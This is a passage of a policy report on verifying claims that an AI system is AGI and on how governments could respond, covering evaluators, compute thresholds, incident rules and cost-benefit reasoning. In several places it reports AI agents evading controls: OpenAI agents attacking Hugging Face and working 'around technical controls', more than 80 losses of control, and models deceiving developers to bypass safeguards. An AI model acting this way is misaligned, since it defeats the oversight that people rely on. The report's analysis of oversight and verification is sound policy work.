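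Independent testers can check whether a company's published scores are accurate. ARC Prize did this on the day GPT-6 Astra launched, though the dispute over its two harnesses shows that a score can depend heavily on the settings. Testers also need to know which test problems the company has already seen. In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had paid for its FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch had kept back a separate set of problems to check whether OpenAI's models did equally well on questions the company had never seen.

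Testers can go further by writing new tasks after the system has finished training. They would need a lot of them to confirm a high level of reliability. Suppose a company says its system fails at fewer than 1% of ordinary office tasks. If testers try n randomly chosen tasks and see no failures, a standard rule of thumb gives:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3/n, with 95% confidence

Supporting the claim would therefore take about 300 tasks without a single failure, and supporting it separately for each of ten abilities would take 3,000. Refuting it would take fewer tasks. If the true failure rate were 1%, a run of 100 tasks would produce five or more failures only about once in 300 runs.

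The calculation works only if the tasks are a fair sample of office work, and people who disagree about what AGI means will also disagree about whether they are. The questions are also hard to keep secret, because a company that runs the model on its own servers can see them as soon as the testers send them. Testers could insist on running the model on separate computers, or use each question only once. Comparing the system with people on a month-long project would take a month, however fast the system is, because the people need that long to finish.

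Trials in real workplaces would be the best test of OpenAI's Charter definition, which is about economically valuable work. A small trial that METR ran in 2025 shows why users' impressions of AI assistance aren't enough. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers and randomly chose which of 246 tasks they could use AI tools for. Afterwards the programmers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tasks where AI was allowed had actually taken them 19% longer. The tools date from early 2025, so the result isn't evidence about Astra, but people could still misjudge how much a newer system helps them.

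A trial of AGI would have to give the system whole jobs in many occupations and count how often a person stepped in. By the time the trial ended, supporters could dismiss a poor result as out of date, unless the company had kept the tested version running so that everyone could discuss the same system.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone working inside the company could examine what outsiders normally can't see, including the training data, the failed runs and any unreleased models.

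In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised "embedded evaluators", meaning outside experts with access similar to an employee's. Both companies have since chosen evaluators, but OpenAI's first agreements are much narrower than that description.

OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. METR and another safety organization, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to its offices from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the company could remove sensitive information from it. The summary came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the three-week visit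 ended.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. Apollo Research will put six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of some of OpenAI's safety tests, and Goodfire will examine how the models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

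The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's agreements with evaluators fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the agreements as a retreat.

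Apollo got better publication terms than the summer evaluators. OpenAI can ask it to remove information that is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can tell readers how the missing information affects its conclusions. In a dispute over AGI, these terms would at least let outsiders tell whether an evaluator had found nothing or had found something it couldn't publish.

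Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but a skeptic would have reason to doubt a verdict that helped Anthropic.

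These evaluators look for deception, weak monitoring and other safety problems, which a system can have at almost any level of ability. None of them has the job of deciding whether a system is AGI. A company that wanted to prove an AGI claim could let the same people examine its training data and internal results, but it would have to ask them to assess that claim and probably give them more time.

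Competitors also have the expertise to test an AGI claim. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's released models. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that a later deal for mutual testing reached the contract stage and then collapsed. A rival's confirmation of an AGI claim would be unusually convincing, but a company has little reason to show its best work to the competitors most able to copy it.

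### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, under their earlier names, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model and an updated version of Claude before their release in 2024. The tests covered abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development. Government testers can use secret questions and consult weapons experts whom a company couldn't easily hire, so they are well placed to confirm or refute a claim that a system is dangerous in one of these fields.

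Neither institute is known to have a procedure for certifying AGI. They could run a broader set of tests if a company asked them to, but their governments would have to choose a definition first. The institutes would also need enough time. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with some later models. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities had emerged only two months into testing. The 30 days of voluntary access in President Trump's June order could therefore be too short even for the cyber tests that the order covers.

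A government can test a foreign system without permission if the developer lets anyone download it. The American center did this with several DeepSeek models in 2025 and concluded that they lagged behind American ones. Its methods were public, but it is part of the US Commerce Department, so Chinese readers had reason to question its neutrality. Officials in Beijing would be just as suspicious if the center confirmed an American company's claim to have built AGI.

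### Proving it to a rival state

Governments would find it harder than companies to prove such a claim, because the evidence that would convince a rival could also help that rival. An inspector who studies the training method may learn how to copy the system. One who tours the data center learns which cables and cooling pumps to attack, and one who uses the model for a week might learn how to trick it.

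*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) describes this as a trade-off between transparency and security. An agreement needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but not so much that it exposes an honest country to attack. Sometimes no amount of monitoring does both. Satellites could count missile launchers during the Cold War without revealing how to build one, but they can't identify AGI.

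Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston (2014) proposed a way to verify a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. Inspectors would fire neutrons through the warhead at detectors that its owner has secretly preloaded with counts. If the warhead matches a genuine one, the final count is uniform and reveals nothing about the design, while a fake leaves a visible pattern. But the method requires a genuine warhead for comparison, and there is no agreed example of AGI to compare a new system with.

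Most proposals for checking AI between countries are about computing power. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, including satellite images, energy monitoring, inspections of data centers and chips that report their location or use. Yonadav Shavit (2023) worked out one scheme in detail in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*:

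1. Chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they are training.
2. The developer later gives an inspector a record of how it trained the model.
3. The inspector repeats short, randomly chosen parts of the training and checks that the results match the fingerprints.

The scheme would make it hard to hide a training run larger than a treaty allowed, but it wouldn't show what the finished model can do. Suppose inspectors establish that a laboratory ran 100,000 chips for 100 days, and that each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. The laboratory could have used at most about 3.5 × 10²⁶ calculations for training. If rivals had used ten times as many without getting close to AGI, the claim would look doubtful, though the laboratory might have found a more efficient method. Even if the laboratory had used ten times as many as anyone else, its model might still not be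 AGI.

People can sometimes prove an ability without revealing their method. In 1535 the Italian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia, who had secretly learned to solve certain cubic equations, accepted a public contest with a rival, Antonio Fior. Each set the other 30 problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's within two hours, and Fior solved none of his. Everyone could check the answers, but Tartaglia kept his method to himself for several more years.

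A government could test a rival's claim by sending the rival a thousand new problems and asking for the answers within an hour. If each problem would take an expert a full day, the rival couldn't cheat by hiring more experts. The Riemann proof worked somewhat like this, since it gave the public evidence of what Claude could do while Anthropic kept the model private.

A contest works only if the answers are much easier to check than to find. This is true of many problems in mathematics and programming, but much less so of running a company or advising a general. A contest could therefore convince a rival, perhaps within a day, that the system was extraordinary at some kinds of reasoning, but it would leave open whether the system was AGI.

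### Who could give a ruling?

A ruling on whether a system is AGI might be useful even if scientists kept arguing. OpenAI and Microsoft once needed one for their contract. According to documents quoted by Willison, an earlier agreement had linked AGI to systems capable of producing about $100 billion in profits for investors. An accountant could measure those profits, but a very profitable advertising system might meet the test without being generally intelligent.

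In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. OpenAI said it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to seek a positive verdict and Microsoft a reason to resist one. The companies don't seem to have named the panel's members or published the test it would use.

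The panel never ruled. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced a simpler agreement, in which Microsoft's license lasts through 2032 however far the technology advances, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. The payments now run through 2030, with a cap, and no longer depend on AGI. Both companies had good reason to want a clear definition of AGI, but they chose fixed dates instead. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) notes that OpenAI also has no formal duty to announce AGI if it gets there.

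Elon Musk tried to get a court to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI when he sued OpenAI in February 2024. He claimed that it was, and that Microsoft's license therefore did not cover it. He cited a paper in which Microsoft's own researchers reported seeing "sparks" of AGI in the model. Musk withdrew the case that June, a day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, so the judge never had to define AGI.

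A court can order a company to hand over internal records and question its engineers under oath, which gives it better access than most outsiders have. But it would decide what "AGI" meant in a particular contract, and whether one side had shown that its reading was more likely than not to be right. The answer could differ under another contract. A lawsuit with appeals can also take years.

Prediction markets respond much faster. In the week after the Riemann announcement, the price of a bet that P versus NP, another famous problem, would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%, according to thezvi, who thought this was an overreaction. Such a price is useful to outsiders as a measure of what traders believe, but somebody still has to decide who has won the bet.

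That decision can be difficult. In 2025 people traded more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He appeared in a black jacket that several news outlets called a suit, but after a dispute the market resolved to "No". Everyone could see the jacket, so more access wouldn't have settled the dispute.

Forecasting websites try to avoid this by writing detailed criteria. To count for Metaculus's question about the first general AI, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test against skilled questioners and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. It must also be able to assemble a complicated model car when connected to suitable robotic equipment. These criteria would give a clearer answer than simply asking whether a system is AGI, but a system that had automated most office work could still fail if it couldn't assemble the car.

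Agreement among a panel could also settle the claim. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel of experts and people with strong forecasting records when most of them will agree that AGI exists. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that this agreement would come before 2100.

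The institute could poll its panel within weeks of an AGI claim. It would learn whether a fixed group of informed people had changed their minds, which is hard to judge from the experts journalists happen to call. The panelists would still need evidence from the other checks, because being on the panel wouldn't give them access to a closed system. Since the test requires only a majority, the panel could meet it even if nearly half its members thought AGI didn't exist.

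## How can governments act before the claim is settled?

A government would probably have to respond to an AGI claim long before most experts agreed whether it was true. Some researchers think this is less of a problem than it sounds, because the right response doesn't depend on whether a system counts as AGI.

AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that a company's announcement that it has built AGI is "not an actionable event". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published it in May 2025, after OpenAI's o3 model had led some commentators to say that AGI had arrived. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal, its success was unmistakable once a bomb exploded, and the bomb changed the world almost at once. They expect AGI to be hard to recognize and slow to have an effect.

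They argue that a new technology changes an economy only as people learn to use it, which took decades for electricity and computers. They also doubt that any country could keep a lead for long, since hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI and its methods spread quickly. Finally, they distinguish a system's capability from its power, arguing that a very capable system is dangerous only if it can act on the world, and that people can choose how much access to give it.

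The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face made that last point less convincing, because nobody had chosen to give OpenAI's agents that access. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI itself called the attack evidence that AI agents can now "work around technical controls". The attack also shows that serious risks can arise before a company uses the AGI label, since it came almost two months before OpenAI's president talked about an "AGI era".

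The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) makes this second argument. It summarizes a meeting of about 80 people from government, industry and research at the US Capitol in September 2025. Participants broadly agreed that the risks grow gradually as AI systems get better at reasoning and working on their own, and don't depend on a single milestone. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd call the threshold "potentially unknowable" but expect advanced AI to transform economies and armies either way.

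People can reject AGI as a milestone for very different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change and tell businesses and governments to take a long view. The federation thinks the danger could grow quickly and recommends "no-regrets" steps, which would be useful whether or not AGI is close. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, funded and co-hosted the meeting, so the participants may have been more worried than officials usually are.

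### Why governments can't ignore the label

Other people may not follow Narayanan and Kapoor's advice. After an AGI claim, investors can sell software shares, voters can demand a pause, and a rival state can start sabotaging data centers. A finance ministry would have to deal with a market crash even if the supposed AGI was an ordinary chatbot.

Delay would also be harmful if being first gave a lasting advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a lead of a few months hardly matters when a technology takes decades to spread. That is a good argument for the economy, but they say in a footnote that their essay leaves out military AI. A cyberweapon of the kind Mitre described to the Senate wouldn't have to spread through an economy to matter, because one army would only have to use it once.

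They also admit they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. They want early warning of it, but point out that definitions of AGI don't measure it. By November 2026, recursive self-improvement had become the main worry in Washington and Sacramento. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that new evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI had convinced many people that the companies were getting close to it. Some thought it could happen by the following summer.

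A government can treat the word "AGI" as poor evidence about a system and still prepare for how people will react to the claim. Its rules for the system itself need to depend on something officials can observe.

### Training compute

Governments can most easily observe how much computing a developer used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers.

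The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Developers above it must publish a report when they release a model. Those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

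Neither law mentions AGI. If a company announced AGI tomorrow, its duties would depend on the size of the model and what the company did with it.

| Who makes the claim | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A large company that sells the model | Applies in full | Applies in full |
| A large company that keeps the model to itself | Probably doesn't apply yet | Requires confidential risk summaries |
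| A start-up with a much more efficient method | Applies only if the Commission designates the model | Probably doesn't apply |
| A foreign state that keeps the model secret | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

The gap in the second row comes from the European definition of a general-purpose model. *Article 51* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that the definition excludes models a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market. An unreleased AGI could qualify, although a company that used one throughout its business might have trouble calling it research. California's law is better on this point, but it exempts the summaries from public records requests, so the public wouldn't see them.

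The Commission can deal with the start-up by designating a smaller model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. An AGI announcement could prompt such an alert, though the panel would still need some evidence of what the model can do.

Compute thresholds also can't separate AGI from other large models. The laboratory with 100,000 chips in the earlier inspection example would pass the European threshold in about three days and the Californian one in 29. The thresholds go out of date as methods improve. If the computing needed for the same result halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take fewer than 10²⁵ within four years. For this reason, the Commission has the power to adjust its threshold.

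Compute is still a reasonable way to decide which companies officials should watch. A company knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts, and it can't escape the rules by calling its model something other than AGI.

### Dangerous capabilities, incidents and jobs

Rules based on what a model can do target the danger more directly. The Federation of American Scientists suggests watching for the ability to automate much of AI research, to work alone for long periods, or to contribute meaningfully to military decisions. President Trump's June order already uses cyber capabilities in this way, though participation is voluntary.

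Legislators had started to consider stronger versions by late 2026. A report commissioned by California's governor proposed letting the state "cap" recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan added the risks of self-improvement to her FRONTIER Act. Both are only proposals, although Hashim and colleagues report that California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to start work on the state's proposal in January. OpenAI's leaders have backed the general idea. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) quotes Sam Altman and Greg Brockman as writing that companies should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing "successive capability thresholds".

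These rules work only if someone tests the right model properly. A company that chooses the tests can influence whether its model crosses the threshold, so officials need to be able to run their own tests.

Incident rules can work without anyone predicting what a model can do, but they depend heavily on how they define an incident. In California, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards also counts if it greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face isn't known to have hurt anyone, so it may have fallen outside the definition.

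California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. The state said OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That was more than the company had disclosed publicly. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A better rule would also require reports of near misses, though officials would have many more reports to read.

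Congress might pass a law requiring incident reports. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin sees signs that both parties could support one after the November elections. A bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, or 67 to override a Trump veto.

Governments can also set aid to increase automatically when unemployment rises. In the United States, for example, workers can already claim extra weeks of unemployment benefits when the unemployment rate in their state passes a set level. A rule like this helps people whether they lost their jobs to AGI, weaker AI or a recession. But it takes effect only after jobs have been lost, and it would give governments no information about a system that a company hadn't yet put to work.

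### Cheap steps and drastic ones

Some steps have no automatic trigger, so officials must decide whether a claim is likely enough to justify them. An example with invented numbers shows why they should consider small steps first.

Suppose a country would lose 100 units by ignoring a true AGI claim. A small, reversible step, such as sending in testers and helping the company guard its model, would use up 2 units and prevent 40% of the loss. A drastic step, such as taking control of the project, would use up 30 units and prevent 80%. By the threshold rule for preventive action, the small step is better than doing nothing if the claim has more than a 5% chance of being true (2 ÷ 40), and the drastic step is better than doing nothing if that chance is more than 37.5% (30 ÷ 80).

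If a government gives the claim a 50% chance, the drastic step has an expected loss of 40 units and the milder step has one of 32. The government should therefore not take the drastic step, even though 50% is above the 37.5% threshold at which it becomes better than doing nothing. The drastic step is better than the milder one only above 70%. An adviser who compares a drastic step only with doing nothing will make it look more attractive than it is.

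The government could also take the cheap step immediately and spend one more unit on a month of testing. For simplicity, suppose the test shows for certain whether the claim is true, and that a later drastic step would replace the cheap one.

| Choice | Expected loss if the claim is 50% likely | Expected loss if it is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 | 80 |
| Cheap step only | 32 | 50 |
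| Drastic step at once | 40 | 46 |
| Cheap step and a test, if the drastic step would still avert 80% afterwards | 28 | 43 |
| Cheap step and a test, if it would avert only 60% afterwards | 33 | 51 |

If the drastic step works just as well a month later, testing is the best choice in both columns. The government loses the 30 units only if the claim turns out to be true.

If a month's delay cuts the benefit of the drastic step to 60%, the test is useless because the government wouldn't take that step even after a positive result. The drastic step would save only 20 more units than the cheap one and cost 30. The government should act without testing, taking the cheap step if the claim is 50% likely and the drastic step if it is 80% likely.

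A month of testing probably wouldn't settle whether a system is AGI, but it doesn't have to. The loss of 100 units comes from a specific ability, such as disabling power grids or speeding up AI research enormously. Testers have a much better chance of finding out in a month whether the system has such an ability.

Companies could set aside time for testing before anyone claims to have built AGI. According to Phillips, Anthropic said on 30 November that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve its successors. Two weeks is short, but outsiders could use a fixed delay like this to test the model without having to argue for the time during a crisis.

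The example leaves out how companies would adapt. If a government responds to every claim that is more than 5% likely to be true, a company can get its attention by exaggerating. The response should therefore not include anything a company would lie to obtain, such as money or priority for electricity. It should also end on a fixed date unless officials renew it, since programs tend to outlast the claims that prompted them.

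American officials took a drastic step in 1976 when they could have taken a more limited one first. After a new strain of influenza killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the country. The government could have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus spread. Instead, it vaccinated more than 40 million people. No epidemic came, and the program stopped that December after some recipients developed a paralyzing nerve disorder. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticized officials for deciding more at the start than they had to.

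### Preparing for the announcement

Governments can do some of this work before anyone announces AGI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should try to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and keep its long-term options open. The preparations below fit that advice because they would help whether a claim is true or false.

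A government could agree in advance with each leading developer on how soon testers may arrive after a major claim, which models and records they may examine, and what they may publish. The collapse of the testing deal between OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that such terms are hard to agree on, and talks would probably be even harder in the week after an AGI claim. Access would cost little compared with training a model, but the company would have to reveal some of its secrets.

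Such a visit might look like an endorsement. A company could tell investors that the government was testing its AGI, and most people would conclude that the company had built one. Officials can reduce this problem by applying the same terms to every developer above a compute threshold and forbidding the company to advertise the visit. Developers may also shape the terms to suit themselves. Hashim and colleagues quote an open letter, signed by both critics and supporters of rapid AI development, that accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation".

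Access terms also have to cover what happens when a company reports a problem. The Federation of American Scientists wants secure channels through which companies can report problems without fear of "unclear or punitive responses". OpenAI told California's attorney general about its losses of control, and the state then used the number of incidents in its lawsuit. Other companies may decide to disclose less as a result. But if governments promised never to punish what a company reports, a negligent company could escape the consequences by confessing. A narrower promise that protected prompt reports but not the underlying conduct would be easier to defend.

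Governments can maintain a standing technical team, and Britain has the clearest example. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a December 2026 press release from 10 Downing Street, describes how the AI Security Institute briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham on the growing risks. He also questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about their own research. A government without such a team would have had to rely on the companies' answers. The release doesn't show how good the advice was, but it does show that an existing team can reach a national leader quickly.

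Britain's latest budget provides another £500 million for AI testing, cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, so the $84 million a year that IFP wants for the American testing center is a better guide to what a testing team costs. The main difficulty is keeping the team independent, because it needs the companies' cooperation to see unreleased models and its staff may hope to work for them later. Secret advice would make this worse, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the team had been too trusting. Burnham asked the institute to publish a letter on the risks, which at least let other experts criticize its assessment.

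Governments could issue public statements that admit uncertainty. Officials could draft most of a statement in advance and fill in the details on the day. It might read: "The company says it has built AGI. Our testers have checked its cybersecurity results but nothing else. We don't yet know whether the claim is true, and we will report again on Friday."

Some evidence suggests that people accept honesty about uncertainty. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people. Trust in a figure fell only slightly when a report gave a range around it, but fell more when the report used a vague verbal warning. The experiments covered subjects such as unemployment statistics, so people might react differently to a frightening claim about AI.

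A statement like this takes little time to prepare, but it can make a government look weak or make a baseless claim seem to deserve an official reply. Officials may also drop their own caveats. In the British press release, Burnham thinks the world "could be approaching" a moment when AI develops with little or no human involvement. A few paragraphs later, he says the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", which is the version most newspapers would quote.

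A rival state could mistake a government's precautions for preparations to attack, so officials can agree beforehand who will call the rival and what that person may reveal. RAND's Michael Chase and William Marcellino argue that the prospect of AGI will raise tension between the United States and China but could give both countries a reason to cooperate on reducing risks. The evidence on whether such calls work is mixed, since China has declined them during past crises.

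Calls to a rival cost little money, but they carry a political risk because opponents can accuse the government of giving secrets to an enemy. The rival may also learn how little the government knows about its own company's system. A call that only describes what officials are doing and why gives away less than one that discusses what the system can do.

Governments would also need to contact their allies. The Federation of American Scientists advises Washington to consult allies before taking major action on AI supply chains. Otherwise, countries such as the Netherlands could learn about the action from the news. Britain has offered to share its institute's expertise with other governments and wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during its presidency in 2027. Britain's expertise would be most useful to countries that can't test a frontier model themselves,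 although they would still have to decide whether to trust the British testers.
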